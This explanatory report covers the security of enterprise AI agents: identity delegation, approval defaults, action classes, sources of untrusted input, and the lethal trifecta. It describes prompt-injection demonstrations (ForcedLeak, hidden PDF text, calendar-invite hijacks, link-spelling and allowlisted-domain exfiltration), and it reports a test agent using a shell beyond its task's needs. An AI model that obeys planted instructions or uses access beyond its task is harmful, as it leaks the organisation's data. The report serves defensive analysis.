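# Security of enterprise AI agents that read confidential documents and act in business software

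## What an enterprise agent is and whose authority it uses

An enterprise agent is a language model that an organisation allows to read its data and call software functions over several steps, with little or no supervision. Companies use agents to answer questions from internal files, update customer records, sort support tickets and manage cloud systems. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can send an email or change a record itself, using credentials the organisation has given it.

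Those credentials raise the familiar security question of who may open or alter what. Agents complicate it because the text that steers them comes from several sources. The employee who made the request and the agent's builder each write some of it, and the rest comes from people who wrote the emails and documents the agent reads, some of whom don't work for the company.

### The agent loop

An employee can start an agent's run by typing a question, or software can trigger one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the help page for agents that customers build inside ChatGPT, describes runs that start on a schedule, through a call from another program, or when someone posts in a connected Slack channel.

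The software around the model then gathers text into the model's context, which is all the input the model receives for its next step. For ChatGPT's agents, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists sources including the builder's instructions, attached files, memory, connected applications and the conversation in the Slack channel.

The model uses that context to generate either an answer or a tool call. A tool is a function the model can call, such as querying records, sending mail or editing a DNS entry (the record that points a web address at a server). The call is text that names the function and fills in its arguments. Separate software runs the function and appends the result to the context. The model then generates the next step from the enlarged context, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. Goel (2026) describes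 the same pattern in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a preprint from Microsoft, and stresses that the environment in which the tools run supplies the authority.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to look into a customer's complaint and draft a reply. The agent calls a tool to fetch the customer's record, then another to fetch the customer's recent emails, then a third to save a draft. When the model generates the third call, its context contains several paragraphs written by the customer as well as the employee's request. The customer's text can influence what the model does next, including which tool it calls.

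### Tools, connectors and MCP

An agent gets its tools through connectors, which are authorised links between the agent and an application. A connector supplies both the tools and the credentials to use them. Someone who connects an agent to a file store therefore decides both what the agent can do there and whose authority it uses, often in a single click.

Developers used to write custom code to connect an agent to each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which applications offer tools and data to agents, replaces much of that work. *What is Model Context Protocol?*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares it to USB-C, which uses one kind of plug for many devices. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it, according to Forkast's trade-press glossary entry, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

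In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the host is the application that contains the model, the server is the program that offers tools or data, and a client inside the host connects the two. A server can offer "tools" for the model to execute, "resources" that supply data, and "prompts", which are message templates. Adding a server gives an agent new functions and, usually, a new source of text. Tool descriptions are also text from outside, and under the specification, developers should treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

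The same specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce this, so the protection depends on how each company builds its product. By default, ChatGPT's agents have an approval step before any action that writes to an application, which means they pause until a person confirms the action. OpenAI explains that the builder can change this setting to "Never ask" for some applications.

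The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP removed the lasting session between client and server that appears in older descriptions. According to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities. A server that needs to keep track of something between calls issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument.

### Three kinds of product

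Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini Enterprise and ChatGPT workspace agents cover the widest range of material. Copilot draws on a user's documents, emails, calendar, chats, meetings and contacts, and Microsoft says it shows only what that user has permission to view. ChatGPT's workspace agents connect to applications such as Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack, and to the customer's own MCP servers. An employee can build an agent and publish it to colleagues, so the person asking the questions may not be the person who set up the connections.

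A second type of agent works inside a single business application. Salesforce sells Agentforce for its customer-records software, and ServiceNow sells Now Assist for the system many companies use to handle IT requests and incidents. These agents have less material to read than a workplace assistant, but they work where the business keeps its official records, and customers or other outsiders may have written parts of those records.

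Operations and coding agents connect to monitoring systems, code repositories and cloud administration. Their authority is harder to list because much of it comes from the machine they run on. In one of Goel's scenarios, a coding agent runs in a container, an isolated software environment, that also holds passwords and access keys for other services. Any command the agent runs can use those keys, although nobody granted them for the task. In another scenario, an agent with few permissions can start an automated pipeline that tests and deploys software. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so a list of the agent's own permissions would understate what it can bring about.

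An agent may also use authority that its task does not require. Goel gave a test agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a task that needed only reading and writing files, but in four of ten runs the agent used a general command shell instead. The set-up was deliberately small, and ten runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen in real deployments.

These products overlap. A workplace assistant with an MCP connection to a ticketing system can do some of what a ticketing agent does, so the list of connectors is more useful for assessing security than the product's name.

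### How many companies run agents

The best-known adoption figure comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion say their organisation is scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. About two in ten of all respondents report scaling agents across the whole enterprise. Agents are most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which also have access to much internal material.

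These percentages are self-reported. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 participants in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's share of world output. Of the 1,490 who answered a question about their own use of AI, 1,078 were top executives or senior managers, who may know more about a programme's ambitions than about what is running. The questionnaire defined agents as systems that can autonomously plan and carry out multiple steps in a workflow, which is close to the sense used here. The report does not define "scaling", so a company with one heavily used agent in its IT department could fall into the 40%.

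The larger gap for security is that Tinkoff and colleagues give no figures on what the agents may read, whether they have write access, or whose credentials they use. The survey is decent evidence that large companies are moving agents past the trial stage, but it cannot show how many of those companies are exposed to any particular attack.

### Delegated and service identity

When an agent calls a tool, the application that receives the call checks an account's permissions to decide whether to allow it. Under delegated identity, the agent acts with the permissions of the user running it. Under service identity, it acts with its own account, which may have permissions that the user lacks.

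Microsoft documents both arrangements for Foundry, its platform for building agents. In the delegated version, the user signs in, and the platform exchanges the user's sign-in token (a digital pass that proves identity) for one that carries the agent's identity and the user's permissions. The agent can then reach only what the user has consented to and may access. In the unattended version, no user takes part. The platform obtains a token for the agent itself, exchanges it for one that is valid only at the target service, and sends that with the tool call. The target service allows or refuses the call based on the roles an administrator has assigned to the agent.

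In a hypothetical case, a company builds an agent to answer questions about personnel policy and gives it a service account that can read the whole personnel file store. The store also contains a spreadsheet of planned redundancies. A sales employee who doesn't have permission to open the spreadsheet asks the agent which sales jobs will be cut next year. The agent searches the store under its service account. The file store confirms that this account may read the spreadsheet and returns the rows, which enter the agent's context and then its answer. The permission check worked as designed, but it checked the agent's account instead of the employee's.

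In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the maker of an agent can connect tools with their own credentials. Microsoft warns that anyone who then uses the agent might retrieve information, or perform actions, that only the maker's account permits. Microsoft leaves this option on by default, alongside the safer one that makes each user sign in. A maker's personal account is arguably a worse choice than a dedicated service account, because it gives access to everything the maker has accumulated over years of work. OpenAI gives a similar warning about shared connections and advises builders to use a service account with only the access the job requires.

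A Salesforce agent's authority depends on its type. Agents for employees follow the permissions of the person they are helping, according to Salesforce, while agents that serve customers run under an assigned user of their own. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) highlights the risk that employees without broad read access to sales opportunities can invoke an agent whose service user has it. Obsidian sells security software for such applications and has an interest in raising alarm, but Microsoft describes the same mechanism in its own product.

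ServiceNow agents use delegated authority by default. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent runs as the "dynamic user", the logged-in person who invoked it. Administrators can instead assign an "AI user" with privileges that the person lacks. ServiceNow checks whether the person may invoke the agent before it applies the agent's identity. The access list therefore controls who may invoke the agent, and ServiceNow states that it does not govern what the agent may do once it is running.

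Delegated identity would close this gap, but companies have practical reasons to avoid it. An agent that runs at three in the morning has no user present to sign in. Microsoft notes that scheduled and background agents in Copilot Studio fail if an administrator forbids makers' credentials. Slack cannot pause a run to let each person who addresses the agent authenticate, so OpenAI generally relies on shared connections there.

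A service account can also give an agent less access than a delegated identity would. Glean, a vendor of workplace search and agents, notes that an agent running as an executive inherits all of that executive's access, whereas an administrator can cap the access of a service credential. This helps only if the administrator sets the cap low. Either way, the main concern is the agent's reach, meaning all the data and systems that its credentials open, whether or not the task needs them. An agent with a delegated identity can reach whatever the user can, while one with a service identity can reach whatever an administrator granted, perhaps in a hurry and for several agents at once. In Foundry, for instance, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and Microsoft advises customers to treat this as increasing the possible damage.

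### The confused deputy and indirect prompt injection

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The personnel agent comes close to being one, although the sales employee simply asked. Someone who isn't a user of an agent can also benefit from its authority if text they wrote enters its context.

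In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system, but the recruiter's own software delivers the instruction to the model.

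Delegated identity offers no protection in such a case. The recruiter is a legitimate user, the token is genuine, and the application receives a permitted call from an authorised person's agent. The token exchange does not record which sentence in the agent's context led to the call. If an executive's AI assistant follows an instruction in an incoming email, it acts with the executive's permissions.

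The cause is that a language model receives the builder's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved email as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a website's form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can label the email as data and train the model to give such text less weight. These measures can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but they don't create a boundary that other software could enforce.

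David C concludes that models are "inherently confusable" deputies and that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. This is an expert's prediction, and research could overturn it. His description of current models is better supported, and it suggests that developers can estimate the damage from an attack by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

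Limiting an agent's permissions to what its tasks require removes some of the danger, since a planted instruction cannot make the agent use a tool it lacks. It would remove most of the danger if the main cause were excess authority, as Goel holds, but many useful tasks need dangerous permissions. An agent that answers mail has to read the mailbox and send messages, and those two permissions are enough for a stranger to extract the rest of the mailbox by emailing the agent instructions.

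## What agents can do in business applications, cloud administration and ticketing

Reading a mailbox and sending messages are two of the simplest actions that vendors offer to agents. Customers choose an agent's tools from the vendor's catalogue and often add their own, so two companies that use the same product can run agents with very different powers. The vendors' documentation lists the actions and which of them require a person's confirmation by default. These defaults differ considerably between products.

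### Business applications

Agents in business software mostly find and summarise information. Agentforce's standard actions retrieve customer records that match a request, summarise a record, answer questions from help articles and draft emails, according to Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce*, a tutorial for administrators. Salesforce also supplies an action that updates records. Some of its agents mainly write to people outside the company. One sends introductory emails to potential customers, responds to their replies and passes promising customers to a salesperson, so it has to read messages from strangers.

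Customers can also build custom Agentforce actions from code and automated workflows they already run in Salesforce, including workflows that call other companies' software. A retailer with an automated refund process, for example, could turn it into an agent action with little new programming. An agent's capabilities therefore depend heavily on what its owner has already automated.

Agents that work across several applications can take a wider range of actions. Glean defines a write action as one that creates or updates data in another system. Its examples include updating records in Salesforce or Jira (Atlassian's ticketing software), creating documents and spreadsheets, sending emails, and adding code to a repository. ChatGPT's workspace agents can send, edit, post and delete content through their connected applications. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions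 in ChatGPT* also lists purchases and changes to sharing or security settings among the actions that may call for extra review.

According to Microsoft, agents built in its Copilot Studio can start work when a document appears, a table changes or an email arrives. The email trigger lets a person outside the company start a run by sending a message. In 2025 Microsoft also announced a computer-use tool that lets these agents operate desktop and web applications through the screen. An agent with this tool can press any button its account can reach, so an administrator can learn little about what it can do from its list of tools.

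### Ticketing

A ticketing system holds requests for IT help, reports of faults and the approvals staff need before making important changes. ServiceNow's prebuilt agents can sort incidents into categories, link them to known problems, suggest fixes and add comments. Its L1 (first-line) IT Service Desk AI specialist resolves routine incidents from start to finish. ServiceNow says it can also submit requests from the company's service catalogue, such as for access to software. At a press demonstration covered by TechTarget, ServiceNow listed password resets, account unlocks and software installation among the specialist's tasks.

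Other ServiceNow agents help administrators configure the system itself. ServiceNow's *AI agents and agentic workflows in Simplified IT Service Management* describes one that creates user groups, assigns roles to them and adds people. Another configures single sign-on, which lets staff log in to many applications with one account. Others write the rules that route incidents to teams, set periods when nobody may make changes, and define who sits on the board that approves significant changes. An assistant for ordinary employees can approve or reject requests awaiting their decision.

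Some of these agents act outside the ticketing system. ServiceNow's *Use agentic AI in Now Assist for IT Service Management (ITSM)* lists a workflow that manages membership of Microsoft 365 groups. ServiceNow also offers its connectors to other products as agents, including one for groups in Microsoft Entra ID, the directory that many companies use for staff accounts. Adding someone to a directory group can give them access to shared files, mailboxes and applications in one step. ServiceNow turns some agents on by default, according to *Use agentic AI in Now Assist for ITOM*, so administrators need to check which ones are already active.

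### Cloud administration

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare let customers use programming interfaces to manage most of what they rent. A program with the right credentials can read logs, edit DNS entries, change who may use a service, create or delete storage, and start or stop servers. An agent gets these powers either through a specific tool for each task or through a command shell, where it can run any command that its credentials permit. The shell is easier to set up, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do with it.

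Small changes in cloud administration can have large effects. A changed DNS entry can send a company's visitors or incoming mail to someone else's server, and a changed access rule can open private storage to the whole internet. Reading logs also carries some risk, because they sometimes contain passwords and access keys. Goel gives the example of a deployment pipeline that fails and writes its keys into an error log. An agent that reads the log to find the fault then has the keys in its context.

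### Which actions wait for approval by default

By default, ChatGPT's workspace agents pause before write actions. OpenAI still advises administrators to set approval and rollback rules before widely releasing agents that can write to external systems.

Glean also pauses write actions for confirmation by default, but only in interactive sessions in its web application. It left the behaviour in Slack and Microsoft Teams unchanged. According to Glean, a separate setting lets scheduled and background agents perform write actions automatically. An agent may therefore ask for confirmation when an employee runs it but not when it runs on a schedule.

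ServiceNow lets developers set approval separately for each tool. According to *AiAgent*, a reference for developers who define agents in code, a tool starts in "copilot" mode unless the developer chooses "autopilot". In copilot mode, a person must approve each resolution before the L1 specialist posts it, while in autopilot mode the specialist posts it directly. *Add tools and information to an AI agent* suggests supervision for agents that can perform sensitive or critical actions. The default is cautious, but developers often start from examples, and the complete example in the developer reference, an agent that collects news, sets all three of its tools to autopilot.

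Agentforce, by contrast, does not require confirmation for newly defined actions by default. Salesforce's *GenAiFunctionDefinition*, the technical description of an agent action, initially sets the field that requires confirmation to "false", though individual standard actions may differ. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers who package actions for other companies always to ask for confirmation before an action alters a customer's data or sends email on a user's behalf. A company that builds the same action for itself gets no prompt unless someone turns it on.

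In Copilot Studio, the maker can tick a box for each action to have the agent ask the user first, as described in Microsoft's *Use plugin actions in Copilot Studio (preview)*. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* recommends asking in sensitive or regulated fields and whenever the agent makes changes for a user. On September 1, 2026, the product roadmap also listed a feature in development that requires approval for a chosen tool regardless of the agent's instructions, for example to send emails, close tickets or process payments (Microsoft, 2026).

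User confirmation is also optional for agents built on Bedrock, AWS's service for developing them. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents it as a safeguard against prompt injection. Workato sells software for connecting business applications, and its agents can create tickets and grant access. Its *User confirmation* warns instead that a model may fill in a plausible but wrong value. Workato's customers enable confirmation separately for each skill.

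These defaults come from business software and from kits for building agents. They do not cover Atlassian's own agents or the operations agents of AWS, Azure and Cloudflare. An administrator has to check the settings of all these agents action by action.

### Six classes of action

Most of these settings divide actions into reads and writes, which puts a corrected phone number in the same group as a new administrator account. Sorting by effect gives six classes:

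1. Read: the agent obtains information and changes nothing in the system it queries.
2. Edit a record: the agent adds, alters or deletes business content, such as a customer's address, a document or the status of a ticket.
3. Communicate outward: the agent causes information to leave the organisation, by whatever route.
4. Change permissions or configuration: the agent alters who may do what, or how a system will behave from then on.
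5. Execute code: the agent runs commands or program text that the model wrote or took from something it read.
6. Create or instruct another agent: the agent sets up or modifies an agent, or supplies text that starts or steers one.

An action belongs to every class whose effect it produces, either directly or through automation it triggers without a further human decision. Most of the hard cases involve such automation.

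Displaying an image can send company data outside the company. To show an image stored on the web, a chat window or email program requests it from the server at the image's address. If the agent wrote that address, the address may contain company data, and whoever runs the server receives it. A rule that requires confirmation for write actions does not apply, because the agent has called no tool. Images from the company's own file store do not carry this risk.

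An agent that searches the web also sends information out, because the query goes to the search provider. If it searches for a client's name together with the client's legal troubles, it discloses both to a third party. ServiceNow notes that if a customer selects Google for web searches, Google routes each request through its global infrastructure, possibly outside the region the customer has chosen for its data.

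An email draft counts as an edit to a mailbox until someone sends it. Sharing a file with an outsider falls into two classes because it changes who may open the file and also lets the contents leave the company. A post in a company chat channel counts as an edit unless the channel includes guests from other companies. Classifying posts this way understates internal leaks, since a summary of everyone's salaries does a lot of damage in an all-staff channel even if it never leaves the company.

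Assigning a ticket is usually an edit that moves it from one team's queue to another's. If the software lets only the assigned team open the ticket, assigning it also grants access, so it is a change of permissions. Changing the rule that assigns tickets, as ServiceNow's routing agent can, is a configuration change that affects every later ticket the rule matches. Approving an access request is a change of permissions if a workflow then grants the access automatically, even if the approval itself edits only one field.

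Scripts are harder to classify. ServiceNow customers can give an agent a script as a tool and run it either supervised or autonomously, according to ServiceNow's *Add a script to an AI agent*. If an administrator wrote the script and the model only supplies a value, its class depends on what it does. For example, a script that unlocks accounts changes permissions. The agent executes code, in the sense used here, when the model supplies the program text, as it does in a command shell. A fixed script can also let the agent execute code if it inserts the model's value into a command. Salesforce tells developers to treat anything a model generates as untrusted, and to check its format and length before other code uses it.

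Some agents instruct other agents. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* describes agents that work with other agents on subtasks. The automation software company UiPath has an assistant with tools that read and modify an agent's definition. All of these tools are on by default, according to UiPath's *Autopilot for Agents tools*.

An agent can also pass instructions to another without messaging it directly. ServiceNow lets an agent start whenever someone creates or updates a certain kind of record. If one agent edits such a record, a second agent starts, and text the first one wrote may enter the second's context. Memory can have a similar effect. OpenAI keeps one memory for each Slack channel where an agent works, so what the agent saves while helping one person could influence what it later does for a colleague.

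### Reversibility, visibility and default approval

The table gives the typical position for each class. Single products depart from it, and the last column reflects the defaults described above.

| Class | Authority needed | Can someone undo it? | Who would notice? | Usual default for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read access to the data | No, but harm usually requires a further step | Rarely anyone, unless staff review access logs | None |
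| Edit a record | Write access to the application | Usually, if the application keeps earlier versions; deletion may be permanent | The record's owner or next reader, perhaps weeks later | Varies: on for ChatGPT's agents, off for new Agentforce actions |
| Communicate outward | Permission to send or share; for images, often nothing beyond displaying an answer | No | The recipient, and sometimes the person whose account sent it | As for edits when the agent uses a sending tool; none for images |
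| Change permissions or configuration | An administrator's role, or part of one | The setting, yes; what people did while it was in force, no | Administrators who review changes, or users when something breaks | Usually the same setting as for edits |
| Execute code | A shell, script tool or pipeline, plus any credentials on the machine | Depends on the code | Operations staff, if their monitoring records commands | Varies by product and tool |
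| Create or instruct another agent | The right to edit or start an agent, or to write where one reads | The agent's definition, yes; its actions, often not | Possibly nobody until the second agent acts | Seldom has a setting of its own |

Undoing a change can take longer than making it, even where the software allows both. An administrator can restore a DNS entry in a minute, but other computers keep copies of the wrong entry until those expire, sometimes for hours. An administrator can withdraw access rights more quickly, but anyone who used them in the meantime keeps the files they downloaded.

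Someone has to monitor an agent's actions to notice a problem. OpenAI's compliance logs record each request an agent makes to a connected application, and 99% of events reach the logs within 30 minutes, which is soon enough to investigate an incident but too late to stop a single email. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, arguing that having logs does not amount to visibility. He notes that OpenAI had the logs of its own agents' recent break-ins and still failed to catch them. Korman's firm works in this market, but his example supports his argument.

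The default settings reflect these differences poorly. If a vendor applies one setting to all write actions, an employee sees the same kind of prompt for a trivial edit as for a change to access rights. OpenAI offers finer control in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where users can allow low-risk actions without confirmation while riskier ones still require it or are refused. Workspace agents have separate settings that let the builder choose approval rules for specific write actions in some applications.

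In the ITPro article, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber suggests a shorter list. He would require human approval for anything irreversible, and names deletions, payments, access changes and external communications. His list covers only the most serious actions in the second class and lets agents make ordinary edits without approval. That seems sensible for a company whose staff cannot confirm actions all day, but it assumes that edits are easy to reverse, and in some applications they are not.

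### Reach and need

An agent needs only the access that its tasks use. It will use the rest only by mistake or because an attacker caused it to.

Suppose a company sets up an agent to answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. The agent only needs to look up invoices by number and draft replies. To save time, an administrator gives it the existing accounts staff role, which also allows it to change suppliers' bank details and export the full supplier list. The agent works well for a year and never changes any bank details. Someone would have complained on the first day if the role had been too narrow, but an unused permission produces no error messages, so nobody has a reason to remove it.

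Product design can give an agent more capabilities than its job requires. Salesforce's Agentforce groups actions into "subagents", each meant for one kind of job. The subagent for general customer records can find, summarise and update records and draft emails, so a company that wants only summaries starts with more actions than it needs. Customers can adjust these groups, but Salesforce classes some standard actions as system actions, which nobody can remove.

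An agent may also become able to do more without any decision about that particular agent, because a connected application can gain new functions after an administrator has reviewed it. OpenAI lets administrators enable all new functions automatically for the workspace, enable only those that read data, or disable them. Some applications do not offer this choice.

ServiceNow's release notes for the L1 specialist describe a component with excess authority. When someone started the Catalog Agent, its tools received all the roles that person's session held. In a highly privileged session, the agent could therefore file catalogue requests with those same high privileges, whether the user asked for them or planted text did. ServiceNow has since restricted the component to the two roles it needs, one for the AI specialist's own work and one for service desk agents. The notes mention no actual abuse.

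Some agents, such as OpenClaw, run continuously on a user's own computer. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that add-ons inherit all of the agent's privileges when it loads them, so an add-on that formats dates would have the same authority as one that manages email. Outgoing calls also share one set of credentials, whichever source prompted them.

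Limiting which functions an agent can call is not always enough, because the values it passes to them also matter. The invoice agent may need to send email, but only to suppliers. ChatGPT's workspace agents have "action constraints" that let a builder limit an email action to recipients at one domain, or let an agent read only one specific document. These constraints restrict the agent's requests but do not filter what the application returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A permitted search for something else can still return an email that contains the word.

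Some products create a similar gap by keeping a synchronised copy of a file store to speed up searches. OpenAI warns that controls on live actions do not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data. An administrator who blocks the action that opens a folder may therefore leave the folder's contents searchable in the copy.

Permissions that an agent needs can be unsafe in combination, which Goel calls a composition risk. He describes an agent that reads a file, processes it and writes the result. Each step is safe on its own, but someone who controls the input file may be able to control what the agent writes and where. In one of his tests, the agent could start an automated pipeline whose scripts sent secrets out. All ten runs without safeguards ended in unsafe behaviour, which shows that such a sequence is possible but not how often it would occur in a company.

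ServiceNow's news-collecting example contains a milder chain. The agent searches the web and saves articles to a company database. It can run up to five searches and ten saves automatically. The task needs both tools, but together they let text from the open web enter an internal database without anyone reading it first. A second agent that treats the database as a trusted source could then act on that text.

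Reviewing tools one at a time will miss such chains. An agent with twelve tools has 12 × 11 = 132 ways to use one tool and then a different one, and far more if it takes three or four steps. Few administrators will check them all, but the six classes let them start with the pairs in which one tool reads something sensitive and the next can send it outside.

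## Untrusted input and the combinations that make it dangerous

An agent can leak a secret by combining two tools, but something has to make it do so. An employee might do this by accident. An outsider first has to get text into the agent's context, and companies offer many ways to do that because they want to hear from customers, suppliers and job applicants.

### Where outsiders can place text

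Email is the most obvious source of untrusted content, and Willison (2025) calls it a perfect one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison is a software developer and one of several people who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. The table lists email and nine other common sources.

| Source | Who outside the company can write it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone who finds the form | When an employee asks about the record the form created |
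| Email | Anyone who knows the address | When it sorts or summarises a mailbox |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send one | When someone asks about the day's meetings |
| Shared document | Its author and anyone with editing rights | When a search finds it or someone wants a summary |
| Support ticket | Customers, or anyone at all in a public issue tracker | When it sorts or answers tickets |
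| Error report | Anyone whose input makes the software fail | When it investigates the fault |
| Security log | Anyone who sends a request, even one the firewall blocks | When it reviews alerts |
| Web page | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | When it browses or searches |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes or updates the tool | Often before the user has asked anything |
| Link that carries a prompt | Whoever made the link | When the user clicks it |

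Some of these sources look internal. A visitor who fills in a "contact sales" form creates a record in the customer database, and any malicious instructions in it can take effect when an employee asks the agent about the record. Researchers at Noma Security, which sells AI security products, used this route in ForcedLeak, a demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce that Willison (2025) summarises. Logs can also contain text from outsiders. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) describes another Noma demonstration, in which text placed in web addresses ended up in logs that an AI assistant read. Freestone works for Kiteworks, a vendor of data controls.

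People can receive calendar invitations they never asked for. ai-era's *Lethal Trifecta*, a set of secondary notes, cites research by Nassi and colleagues in which an invitation hijacked Google's Gemini without a click. The notes also describe how the attack was extended to lights, curtains and a heater.

A document can contain text that its human reader never sees. Willison (2026) describes Abi Raghuram's demonstration against the agent in Notion, a workplace document service. White text on a white background in a PDF made the agent put a client list into a web search. The user only had to ask for a summary of the PDF.

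Tool descriptions get less attention because they look like part of the software. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 284 attacks in the research literature, classifies 51 of them as attacks through the software supply chain or "skills", packaged instructions that an agent can load. The paper concludes that security reviews must cover the wording of descriptions as well as the code. It counts attacks published by researchers, so its figures don't show how often criminals use each route.

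An attacker can also put a prompt in a link. Some assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a click opens the assistant with the question already typed and, in some products, submits it. The attacker's words then arrive as the user's own message, so training the model to distrust retrieved content doesn't help.

### A test based on authorship

Text is untrusted if someone the organisation does not trust could have written or altered it. Where the text is stored does not matter, because the model receives the same words whether they come from a stranger's website or the company's own database.

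The test also doesn't depend on how suspicious the text looks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. Its example is a polite email about restructuring materials, which external researchers tested against ChatGPT in 2025. The attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails about new employees. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text don't usually catch such messages, because doing so would require recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

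Researchers have therefore turned to provenance, or where information came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes systems that classify each input by its source and restrict what untrusted input can influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, includes memory updates among the actions that untrusted data should not influence. Companies can apply the same idea without special software, although some cases require judgment.

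A customer record created from a public form can contain both trusted and untrusted data. The company owns the database and only employees can open the record, but a stranger typed the name and comments, so those fields are untrusted. The company's software generated the record number and creation time, so those fields are trusted. Passing the whole record to an agent as one block of text removes this distinction, so it is safest to treat the whole block as untrusted.

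A firewall log entry also mixes trusted and untrusted text. The firewall adds the time and the rule it applied, but it copies the requested address from the request. An attacker can therefore get text to an agent that reads the log even when the firewall blocks the request from reaching the web server.

An AI summary of outside text is harder to recognise as untrusted because the AI wrote the words itself. Older methods track data by following copies of it through a program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so an attacker's influence can survive even when none of the original wording does. If a summary of a supplier's letter says that invoices should now be paid into a different account, that request still comes from the supplier. A summary is therefore untrusted if any of its sources is.

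Limiting a model's output to a few possible values can be safer. If the model that reads a customer's complaint can return only a number from 1 to 5, the customer can't use it to send text to the next system. The customer can still influence the number, though, and that number may decide which tool runs next.

The last case is an employee's ticket that quotes a customer. The employee signed in properly and the ticketing system names them as the author, but the customer wrote the quoted paragraph, so a check of the author field would wrongly treat it as trusted. A company could provide a separate field for quoted material, though staff in a hurry will paste text wherever it fits. If staff regularly copy outside text into tickets, it is safer to treat all tickets as untrusted.

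Applied strictly, the test leaves a sales or support agent with almost no trusted input. The organisation must also decide whom it trusts, since contractors can write in many internal systems and attackers sometimes steal employees' accounts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to assume that context is untrusted and to prevent it from authorising consequential actions by itself. That seems the right default for agents that deal with the public, but the test helps to identify exceptions, such as an agent that reads only figures from the company's own payroll software.

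### Why a list of approved domains fails

Many companies let agents visit only approved web domains. A domain name shows who runs a site, but whether its content can be trusted depends on who can write on it. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) note in *IPI-proxy* that every wiki page, comment field and third-party widget on an approved domain becomes an entry point once an attacker can write to it. For example, a company that approves a software supplier's website for its manuals might also be approving the customer forum on the same site.

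Ordinary security tests can miss this problem because they usually place hostile text on pages built for the purpose, which an agent restricted to approved domains will never visit. Chen and colleagues built a tool that sits between the agent and the web and inserts test instructions into real pages from approved domains as they arrive. It draws on 820 attack strings from six earlier collections. The paper does not measure how often agents obey them.

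Lists that limit where an agent may send data have a similar weakness, because one domain can serve many customers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to listed domains, but these included the one where Anthropic's customers store files for use with its models. Willison recounts that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in which the agent uploaded a user's files to the attacker's account on that domain. The default list for the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service where anyone can create an address and log the requests it receives. In ForcedLeak, the researchers registered an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list.

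Limiting an agent to exact addresses is safer than limiting it to domains, but the agent can still leak data. Anthropic allowed Claude's page-fetching tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site with links for individual letters. Claude could not open an address it had made up to contain the user's name, but it could spell the name by following the links in order. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

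An approved list is still useful because it excludes attackers who can't write on any listed site or open an account there, but not everything on those sites is trusted input.

### The lethal trifecta

If a company can't keep untrusted text out, it can limit what else the agent has. In June 2025 Willison named a combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image through which an attacker could reach the model
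- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

To steal data, an attacker plants instructions in untrusted content that the agent reads. The agent uses its access to private data to fetch what the instructions specify, then sends it to the attacker through an outward channel. The theft fails if the untrusted content, the private data or the outward channel is missing.

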